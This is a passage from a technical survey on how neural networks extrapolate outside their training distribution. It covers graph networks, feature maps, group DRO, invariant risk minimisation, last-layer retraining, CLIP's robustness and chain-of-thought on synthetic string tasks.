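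Xu and colleagues tested GNNs on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge weights. Taking the minimum over neighboring nodes greatly reduced extrapolation error on shortest paths, but made less difference on the training distribution. Extrapolation error was higher when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

In another task, the network had to find the largest number of edges at any node. Adding over neighbours counts each node's edges, so the network needs a maximum only at the end, when it combines the nodes into one answer. Xu and colleagues prove that a one-layer GNN of this kind learns the task in the NTK regime if all nodes have the same features and the training graphs are varied enough. A GNN that adds at both stages does not extrapolate well.

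The variety condition describes each training graph by a vector of four numbers: the largest degree (number of edges at a node), the smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. The training graphs' vectors must together span four dimensions. Cycles can't meet this condition because all their nodes have two edges, which makes the first two numbers equal. As predicted, networks trained on cycles extrapolated worse than networks trained on trees. Complete graphs, where every node connects to every other, fail the condition for the same reason, but networks trained on them also extrapolated well, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

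The third task, the n-body problem, is to predict the velocities of objects that attract one another by gravity. The pull of object v on object u is proportional to

m_v (x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m is mass and x is position. GNNs that received masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They did better when Xu and colleagues supplied this expression as a feature of each edge, which left only linear steps. The feature adds no information, because the network could compute it from the others, but it contains most of the law that the network would otherwise have to learn.

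### The same data with different features

Aguilar and colleagues compared feature maps, which transform the inputs before the model receives them, on several tasks with known structure. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the target's mean absolute value.

| Target | Features | Model | Training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | x | MLP | 0.3 | 155.9 |
| Sine | sin x, cos x | MLP | 0.3 | 0.3 |
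| Chemical reaction | concentrations | MLP | 0.5 | 24.4 |
| Chemical reaction | with their product | MLP | 1.4 | 16.9 |
| Chemical reaction | with their product | linear regression | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Planets' orbital periods | distance, star's mass | MLP | 6.9 | 79.0 |
| Planets' orbital periods | their logarithms | MLP | 4.4 | 60.9 |
| Planets' orbital periods | their logarithms | linear regression | 4.2 | 3.8 |

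The sine is an unusually easy case because one of the features already equals the target. The features also map every new x to a point on the same circle as the training inputs, so the MLP no longer has to extrapolate.

The training planets orbit within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and taking logarithms still leaves larger distances outside the training range. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of these logarithms, but the MLP's error remained at 60.9 per cent. Linear regression succeeded because it can only extrapolate in a straight line. The MLP's failure doesn't contradict the hypothesis of Xu and colleagues, which is only that some suitable training set exists.

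Choosing the wrong features can cause very large errors outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues fitted linear regressions to noisy values of x² between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. When they took logarithms of both x and y, the error was 1.0 per cent in the training range and 3.2 per cent in the test range. When they took the logarithm of y alone, which suits exponential growth, the error was 3.2 per cent in the training range and above 9,999 per cent in the test range. The exponential function 4^(x−1) equals x² at both 1 and 2, but at 10 it is 262,144 instead of 100.

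Two experiments used more complex data. An image classifier trained to detect tumours in tissue from three hospitals had an AUC of about 0.998 on images from those hospitals, but 0.754 on images from another hospital. (The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984. But just standardising each image's colour channels raised it to 0.987, so the physical model was not necessary.

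In the other experiment, a Transformer trained on yeast DNA had to recognise stretches that code for proteins. Features based on the genetic code raised its AUC on the tuberculosis bacterium from 0.459 to 0.750. They also raised it from 0.745 to 0.962 on yeast, so the benefit was not specific to extrapolation.

### When the right features are not enough

Aguilar and colleagues tested what else extrapolation requires, using artificial targets that were periodic in each of d inputs, so the sine and cosine of each input were exactly the right features. To extrapolate, the model also had to be able to represent how the target combined the inputs, and it needed roughly 4ᵈ training examples or more, which is 256 for four inputs and 65,536 for eight.

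They then made the features slightly wrong by multiplying each input by 0.9 before taking the sine and cosine. The error outside the training range rose from 0.008 to 0.258, still less than the 0.554 without a feature map. The error inside the range fell from 0.008 to 0.004, so someone choosing features by their fit to the training distribution would have picked the wrong ones.

Using the exact features for only some inputs could also be worse than using the raw inputs. When the target depended on interactions among four inputs, these partial features gave errors of 0.503 to 0.599, compared with 0.353 for the raw inputs.

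### Periodic, polynomial and equivariant networks

A designer can also build structure into the network's operations. For example, cosine or sine activations suit periodic targets, but Xu and colleagues found cosine networks hard to train with many inputs and tested them only on targets with one or two inputs.

Rocha and colleagues trained networks with sine activations on sin(x² + y²), using points between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. The training loss was 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. At distances between 2.2 and 4, the error was 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. Both networks did worse there than always predicting zero, which would give an error of at most 1 because the target stays between −1 and 1. The sine activation supplied only part of the target's structure, because the first layer's units are periodic in weighted sums of x and y, while the target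 is periodic in x² + y².

Polynomial networks multiply features together. One design in the survey by Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Hadamard product in deep learning*, computes

yₙ = (Aₙz) ∗ (Sₙyₙ₋₁ + bₙ),

where z is the input, Aₙ and Sₙ are learned matrices, bₙ is a learned vector, and ∗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each layer raises the degree of the polynomial by one. This avoids storing a separate coefficient for every product of inputs, which for cubic terms in 100 inputs would mean up to a million coefficients per output. In practice, designers often insert other activation functions to stabilise training, and the network is then no longer a polynomial.

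A polynomial extrapolates correctly if the target is a polynomial of a suitable degree. Aguilar and colleagues tested this with SINDy, a method that selects a few terms from a library of candidates. Given the raw input x, SINDy recovered the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine with an error of 0.0 per cent inside and outside the training range. When it was fitted to the sine itself, the error was 0.0 per cent inside the range but above 9,999 per cent outside it.

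A polynomial of too high a degree can extrapolate badly because its unwanted terms can have almost no effect on the training data. The four-layer networks with squared activations that failed in Xu and colleagues' tests compute polynomials of degree 8. A leftover coefficient of one millionth on x⁸ changes the output by at most one millionth between −1 and 1, but it adds 100 at x = 10.

An equivariant network has a known symmetry built in, so transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. If the output stays the same, the network is called invariant. For example, a network that receives only a point's distance from the origin gives the same output however far the point rotates around the origin.

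Rocha and colleagues trained networks with rotational symmetry built in on the target 1/r². Their error was 0.049 on the training distribution and 0.046 at new angles. At new distances it was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks. The symmetry determines how the output responds to rotation, but not how it changes with distance.

### Arithmetic units that are hard to train

Neural Arithmetic Logic Units (NALUs), which Trask and colleagues introduced in 2018, have addition and multiplication built in. Each unit computes

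y = g · a + (1 − g) · m,

where a = Σ wᵢxᵢ is a weighted sum and m = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(|xᵢ| + ε) ) is a product of powers of the inputs. The small constant ε avoids the logarithm of zero. The gate g is a sigmoid of another weighted sum of the inputs, and it should be 1 for addition and 0 for multiplication. With weights of exactly 1, −1 or 0, a unit can add, subtract, multiply or divide numbers of any size, apart from the signs of products.

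Training often fails to reach such a solution. A weight of −1 makes the multiplicative path divide by the input, so an input of 0.001 contributes a factor of about 1,000. If a weight becomes negative during training, small inputs can produce very large outputs and gradients. The gate causes another problem because it has no added constant, so g(−x) = 1 − g(x). If the unit selects addition for an input x, it selects multiplication for −x.

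This may explain why NALU failed so badly in the addition experiment of Decugis and colleagues, where the 50 training inputs lay between −1 and 1. The product of 50 such numbers is typically about 10⁻²² in magnitude, so an unwanted multiplicative path would have no visible effect in training. For inputs between −5 and 5, the product is typically about 10¹³ in magnitude.

### Does extrapolation require an exact representation?

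Rocha and colleagues propose a general criterion for these successes and failures. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses for a prediction is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process, so the two agree on every valid input. The representation doesn't have to use discrete symbols, since an exact calculation of a probability also qualifies. The criterion also doesn't restrict how training finds the representation.

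The best evidence that extrapolation depends on matching the network's structure to the task is that the same kind of network succeeds on some targets and fails on others. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and Rocha and colleagues report essentially zero extrapolation error when the training range includes the kink, but it cannot represent x² exactly and fails to extrapolate it. The training data must also reveal the structure. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but three teeth in the training data don't determine where the others are.

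The criterion also applies to parts of a model. If a fitted component fails outside its training range, any prediction computed from its output can fail too. In the rotation example, the network computes r exactly, so it handles new angles correctly. But an MLP fitted to the training distances turns r into the answer, so the network can still fail at distances outside that range.

Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is not a theorem. Taken literally, it is also too strict, because training finds only approximately correct weights, even for |x|. "Essentially zero error" therefore already allows some approximation.

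Shortest paths provide a better test of how much approximation is acceptable. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied GNNs that take the minimum over neighbours. The loss in their theorem is the average error on a small set of simple graphs, plus a penalty η for each nonzero weight. If the loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, every predicted distance satisfies

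(1 − Mε) · d ≤ prediction ≤ (1 + Mε) · d,

where d is the distance after K steps of Bellman–Ford and M is the number of nodes in the training graphs that the source can reach. The result covers graphs of any size, provided that the total edge weight stays below the number used to mark unreachable nodes.

The theorem requires ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K)) for a network with L ≥ K layers and m layers in each MLP. When L, K and m are all 2, this condition keeps the relative error below 5 per cent.

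The proof is based on counting nonzero weights. Implementing Bellman–Ford requires mL + mK + K of them, and a network with fewer cannot fit the training graphs. A network with exactly that number reduces to a sequence of minimum steps with a few scaling factors, and fitting the training graphs keeps those factors close to the correct values.

In experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalised the absolute sizes of the weights, because gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero weights. They trained two-layer networks on small graphs to perform two steps of Bellman–Ford, then ran the trained networks three times to perform six steps. The table gives the average relative error, in per cent, on larger random graphs.

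| Nodes | 2 steps, no penalty | 2 steps, penalty | 6 steps, no penalty | 6 steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 6.2 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 8.8 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 9.5 | 0.41 |

The network's weights are not exact, but an error below 0.5% on graphs of 1,000 nodes is good enough for many purposes. Both networks took minimums, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result. The penalty helped training find weights close to the algorithm's.

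Exactness matters more when errors accumulate. If each run of the network can overestimate distances by 0.4 per cent, the total error can reach 8 per cent after 20 runs and 49 per cent after 100. A small error in the right kind of formula may be harmless for a single prediction. The linear regression on planetary orbits estimated an exponent of 1.493 for distance instead of 1.5, which changes the predicted period by only about 1.6 per cent at ten times the distance.

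### Who supplies the structure

The main objection to building in structure is that the designer must already know it. A designer who can give a network the formula for gravitational attraction has little need for the network to discover it. Rocha and colleagues add that such knowledge doesn't carry over between problems. A network with rotational symmetry built in still has to learn how a force changes with distance.

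However, the designer may not need to know everything about the task. In the shortest-path networks, people built in the minimum operation and the networks learned the addition during training. Standardising colours in the tumour images required no knowledge of what a tumour looks like. But incomplete knowledge can also make extrapolation worse, as it did for the periodic targets when the networks had only some of the right features.

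Building the structure into the network is more reliable than learning it by gradient descent. In one task, Aguilar and colleagues trained sequence models to predict labels that repeated after a fixed number of positions. Positional encodings with the correct period kept the average error at later positions to about 0.2 per cent or less. Encodings with trainable frequencies could represent the same period, but gradient descent did not reliably find it.

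Another approach is to search through candidate structures. Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of choosing features for a sine from four options. Cross-validation within the training range selected the periodic features in 81.3 per cent of 300 trials. Testing each option on data just beyond the range selected them in every trial, but this method requires some data from outside the range and a set of options that includes the right one.

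Rocha and colleagues searched over formulas built from a fixed set of operations. Their search recovered sin(x² + y²) exactly from noiseless data, with no prior information that the target depended on x² + y². The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so the computation needed for such searches increases quickly. Existing methods also still fail to recover many known equations in benchmark tests.

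A search still depends on which operations the designer chooses, although the same set can serve many problems. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from their set, the search returned a wrong formula. Its mean squared error on the training data was about 0.02, compared with about 10⁻³² for the correct formula, so the failure was at least visible without test data.

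## Reweighting, invariance penalties and retraining the last layer

Designers can rarely build the whole structure of an image or text task into a network, because nobody can write a formula for, say, what makes a photograph show a waterbird. Other remedies keep the architecture and change the loss or the training examples, or retrain the last layer.

Researchers usually judge these remedies by worst-group accuracy, because average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose a network is right on 99 per cent of majority examples and 40 per cent of minority examples. If 95 per cent of the test examples belong to the majority, the average is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 40, or about 96 per cent. If the minority grows to half the examples, the average falls to 69.5 per cent. The worst-group accuracy, 40 per cent, is the lowest average that any mixture of the two groups can give.

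### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can be low even if a small group does badly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead chooses the weights that minimise

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. A group is a combination of a label and a spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. Every training example needs a group label, but the network doesn't need one at test time.

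Group DRO removes the majority's advantage in numbers, which is the source of statistical skew. It stops helping once a network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero for every group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested whether preventing a perfect fit would help. The table gives the paper's results as worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

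| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Large penalty on weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" concludes that group DRO brings no improvement at the usual settings, although its own results show worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rising by 17 points. A large L2 penalty and early stopping each helped only when combined with group DRO. A network that can't fit every training example will get some wrong, and training on the average loss concentrates those errors in the smallest groups. With the large penalty, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training images was 35.7 per cent under the average loss and 97.5 per cent under group DRO.

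### Finding the minority from early mistakes

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's early mistakes instead. They train a first network for a limited time, then train a final network on a dataset that repeats many times the training examples the first one got wrong. This works if the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature, so that most of its early mistakes are on examples where the shortcut fails.

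On Waterbirds, the group with the lowest accuracy made up 1.2 per cent of the training images but 19.1 per cent of the early mistakes, which included 87.5 per cent of that group's images. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, so the method seems to work by changing the balance between groups.

Just Train Twice still needs group labels on a validation set, to decide when to stop training the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies. With settings chosen for worst-group accuracy, it reached 86.7 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds and 81.1 per cent on that of CelebA. With settings chosen for average accuracy, these figures fell to 62.5 and 40.6 per cent, lower than ordinary training achieved with settings chosen for worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, a validation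 set of about 120 labelled images was enough, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0 per cent.

### Requiring the same predictor in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The person training the model needs to know which environment each example came from, but not which feature is spurious.

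Invariance penalties assume that a spurious feature's relation to the label changes between environments. Suppose the background of a photograph agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time in one country and 80 per cent of the time in another. For a classifier that sees only the background, the best log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in the first country and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. If the animal's shape is equally reliable in both countries, a single classifier that sees only the shape is best in both.

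IRM therefore looks for features Φ and a classifier β that minimise the average loss, subject to the condition that β is the best possible classifier of those features in every environment. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so in practice IRM minimises

average over environments e of [ R_e(Φ, β) + λ ‖∇_β R_e(Φ, β)‖² ],

where R_e is the loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient with respect to β is zero when no small change to the classifier would reduce the loss in that environment.

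A combination of spurious features can satisfy the condition by coincidence. Suppose each of two spurious features equals the label (1 or −1) times some strength, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their strengths are 3 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 3 in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has strength 4 in both environments, so the same classifier of the sum is best in both. In a new environment with strengths −3 and 1, the sum has strength −2 and the classifier is usually wrong.

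Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this problem is general. They assume unlimited data from each environment, and inputs that are a linear function of core features and d spurious ones. IRM then finds the best predictor based on the core features alone if there are more than d environments, but with d or fewer its solution uses spurious features, and a classifier that uses only spurious features can have a lower training loss than the best one based on core features. Photographs contain many possible cues, while datasets typically cover few environments.

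Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the inputs are a nonlinear function of the features, a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised loss and still fail to generalise. It behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training distribution, but like an ordinarily trained one in environments that differ enough from the training environments. If the spurious correlations reverse in those new environments, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it.

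*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the right features even on very simple problems modelled on the examples that motivated the method, and can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. The practical version is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

Experimental results were also discouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a test suite that trains networks on some environments and tests them on a new one. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods. This is consistent with the large gains from group DRO, because group labels identify the shortcut directly, whereas environment labels only show that something differs between sources.

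### Refitting the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. To test this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
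|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained only on matching backgrounds recognised the birds almost as well as one trained without backgrounds. But all these networks had first been trained on ImageNet, where they could have learned the features for recognising birds.

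Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit above a second picture. The digit was the spurious feature and the second picture the core one. When the two agreed in 95 or 99 per cent of the training images, a linear classifier could identify the core feature from the network's final representation almost as accurately as a network trained on the core feature alone. When they agreed in every training image, the linear classifier still did well if the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on digits paired with these vehicles used only the digit.

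The remedy is to keep the features and change only how the network combines them. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. A penalty pushes the new layer's weights on irrelevant features toward zero.

The next table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on four benchmarks. MultiNLI is a sentence-comparison task with negation words as the shortcut.

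| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Retraining one layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets, with far fewer group labels. But it used the validation examples to fit weights, whereas Just Train Twice and group DRO used them only to choose settings. Retraining also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background helps classify most images from that distribution.

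These results suggest that on common benchmarks, much of the problem lies in how the last layer weights each feature, but that can't hold everywhere. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that no theory yet justifies the assumptions behind these methods. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn spurious features faster than core ones, and last-layer retraining assumes that they learn both. In their XOR problem, a strong enough spurious feature suppresses the core feature inside the network, so a new last layer would probably have little to use.

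### Choosing a tenth of the training data

Group DRO and last-layer retraining still served as baselines in 2026, when Fazla and Hashemi proposed a way to remove the bias from the dataset itself. Their method trains two networks to measure how hard each example's spurious and core features are to learn.

The method trains two networks, the first of which learns the shortcut. After each pass through the data, the method gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly those where the shortcut works. The second network then trains with the shortcut network's log-probabilities added to its own scores. Suppose an image contains water and the shortcut network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. If the image shows a waterbird, the combined loss starts at 0.11, so there is little left to learn. If it shows a landbird, the loss starts at 2.3, and the second network has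 to use the bird itself to reduce it.

Each example gets two scores, its average loss during training in each of the two networks. The method first selects examples that were hard for the shortcut network, on which the shortcut probably fails. It fills any remaining places with examples where the shortcut works, chosen to cover the whole range of difficulty for the core feature. An ordinary network then trains on the selected tenth of the data.

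The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the coloured-digit dataset, colour matched the label in 99.5 per cent of training images. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are also image datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all data | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 58.7 | 74.1 | 71.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
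| Random tenth, equal groups | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Tenth chosen by the two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Fazla and Hashemi list their method as needing no group labels, even for validation. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, a random tenth of the data with equal numbers from each group did about as well as their method, so balance between the groups may explain most of the gain there. The figures for group DRO and last-layer retraining on the first two datasets come from other papers, so those comparisons are less exact. All four benchmarks are small by current standards. The method can select exceptions to a shortcut only if the dataset contains them.

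### Blocking the directions already used

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tries to overcome simplicity bias even without such exceptions, by preventing a network from reusing the features that earlier networks found.

After training a network, Yunis records the strongest few input directions of each weight matrix (those with the largest singular values), typically three, and starts again from new random weights. If the columns of V are the recorded directions, every gradient G becomes

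G (I − VVᵀ),

which removes the part of the update that lies along them. For example, if the only recorded direction is (1, 0), an update of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The method removes the same directions from the weights, and the list of blocked directions grows after each round.

Yunis tested this on the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues, using a four-layer MLP. In early rounds, swapping the digit for one of the other class made nearly every prediction wrong, while swapping the vehicle had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle produced error rates above 70 per cent, so the network had come to rely on the vehicle. Error on ordinary validation images also rose, because vehicles are harder to recognise than digits.

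The method needs no group labels or environments, but it doesn't identify the core feature. Both features predict every training label, so someone who wanted the network that uses the vehicle would need to know to choose a later round. Choosing by validation accuracy would favour the networks that use the digit.

The benefit largely disappeared in a larger test. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 image classifiers on small ImageNet pictures, then fitted a linear classifier to each group's combined features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 30.4 per cent with blocked directions and 29.8 per cent for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that the later networks learned the same features again in a rearranged form, since two sets of weights can be perpendicular and still compute much the same thing. Accuracy rose to 35.7 per cent when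 Yunis penalised similar internal representations instead of blocking directions. In small language models, that penalty and several other ways of encouraging diversity brought no clear gain. Yunis reports no results for blocked directions in those models.

### Shifts that the labels and data do not cover

Group DRO protects against changes in how common the training groups are, as long as the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. Its objective doesn't limit the loss on a bird photographed in a city street if no training group contains streets. Labeling the groups also requires someone to have noticed the shortcut. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in real applications, even when only the validation set needs labels.

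Last-layer retraining has a similar limit. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and refitted its last layer on pictures of objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy improved on new images with random backgrounds and on objects in front of paintings. It improved only slightly on artistic renderings of the objects themselves, even with 45,000 images for refitting, because the background is not the main change in those renderings.

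Even when the data represent the shift, refitting the last layer is limited by the features the network has already learned. When an object's shape and texture suggested different classes, the original ImageNet network classified it by shape in 21.4 per cent of cases. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0 per cent to 65.1 per cent with refitting and 60.3 per cent with full training.

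## What broader data and large-scale pretraining change

Training on much more varied data can supply evidence that the original training data lack, which changing the loss or refitting the last layer can't do. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and their captions. It classifies an image by picking the short description that fits best. It recognised sketches, paintings and objects in odd positions far better than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs.

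CLIP may do well on sketches because what it learned from photographs carries over to them, which would be extrapolation. Alternatively, its training images may have already included many sketches, so that a test outside ImageNet's distribution was inside CLIP's. Only the first explanation would lead us to expect similar success on inputs that are also rare on the web. To distinguish between the two, researchers have to retrain the model on controlled data.

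### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on shifted ones, models trained on the same data usually fall close to a single line, so a model that does better on ordinary images also does better on shifted ones. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found this pattern across many models and shifts, and called it "accuracy on the line". The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images from new hospitals.

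A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy the line predicts. For networks trained on ImageNet, 68 per cent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicts about 14 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same kinds of object. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches is far above this prediction. In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced the difference to the distribution of CLIP's training data, not to the size of the dataset, the captions or the loss function.

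Models trained on different data can be equally accurate on ordinary test data and still differ greatly when the test distribution shifts. The table compares OpenAI's CLIP with a copy trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. The figures are percentage accuracies compiled by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they are hard for networks trained on ImageNet.

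| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 63.4 | 42.3 | 31.4 |
| LAION-400M | 62.9 | 49.4 | 21.6 |

The LAION model is 7 points better on sketches and 10 points worse on the hard photographs, so neither model is simply more robust.

Models trained on the same data can also deviate from the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, as ResNet-50 models that differed only in random seed did on pixelated images. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy while lowering average accuracy.

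### Removing near-copies of the test images

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP did well on sketches because its training data contained images very similar to the test images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, and of 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69 per cent of the duplicated sketches, but only 35 per cent of those without a similar training image. This correlation doesn't prove the duplicates helped, since sketches of common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied.

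They therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their internal representations in another CLIP model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that image, so the remaining web images were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's photographs were.

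Removing the training images similar to ImageNet-Sketch, 8.3 million of about 201 million, lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. This was still about 30 points above the line for models trained on ImageNet. Removing images similar to any of six test sets lowered ImageNet-Sketch accuracy to 44.1 per cent. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

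The amount of data wasn't the whole explanation either. When web images unlike the test images were discarded instead, accuracy stayed stable until only about 100 million images remained.

If the test included a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs, so CLIP could still learn what sketches generally look like. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this limit and considered removing all sketches, but thought it unclear how a classifier should decide what counts as a sketch.

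### Removing a whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers attempted it (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions, such as drawings and paintings, have flat or simplified texture. Classifiers trained on these labels then sorted a version of LAION with duplicates removed and, with strict thresholds, found 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. At least 6.4 per cent of the images in the 2023 dataset were still renditions, even though the researchers had removed images similar to all six test sets.

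They trained CLIP from scratch on datasets of 57 million images. The table gives mean accuracy, in per cent, on several test sets from which they also removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

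The model trained only on natural images was the best of the four on natural test images and by far the worst on renditions. On most rendition test sets, its accuracy was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on the same number of random web images, and this ratio hardly changed as both training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The gap is expected to persist at larger scales, but this hasn't been tested.

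Natural images helped somewhat with renditions. In other runs, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, and models trained on larger sets needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The 17.8 per cent may slightly overstate what CLIP learns from photographs alone, because the classifier that selected the natural images was about 98 per cent precise, which would leave over a million other images in the training set.

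The two experiments removed different things, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. CLIP needed drawings of some kind, but not near-copies of the test sketches. It may have combined what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about drawing from sketches of other things, which would fit both results. A dog sketch would then be a new combination of familiar features, like the camel on grass. A direct test would remove every drawing of a dog and keep all other drawings. The 2023 experiment came close, but it removed only drawings above a similarity threshold.

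### Reasoning steps outside the training distribution

It is harder to say what lies outside a language model's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on an artificial task. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer.

The task uses two operations on short strings of letters. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the final one.

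The models got the whole chain right every time on the combinations used in training, in 0.01 per cent of cases on new combinations of familiar operations, and never when an operation was new. The next table gives the percentage correct for the intermediate step and the final answer separately.

| Trained on | Tested on | Step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
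| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0 | 100 |

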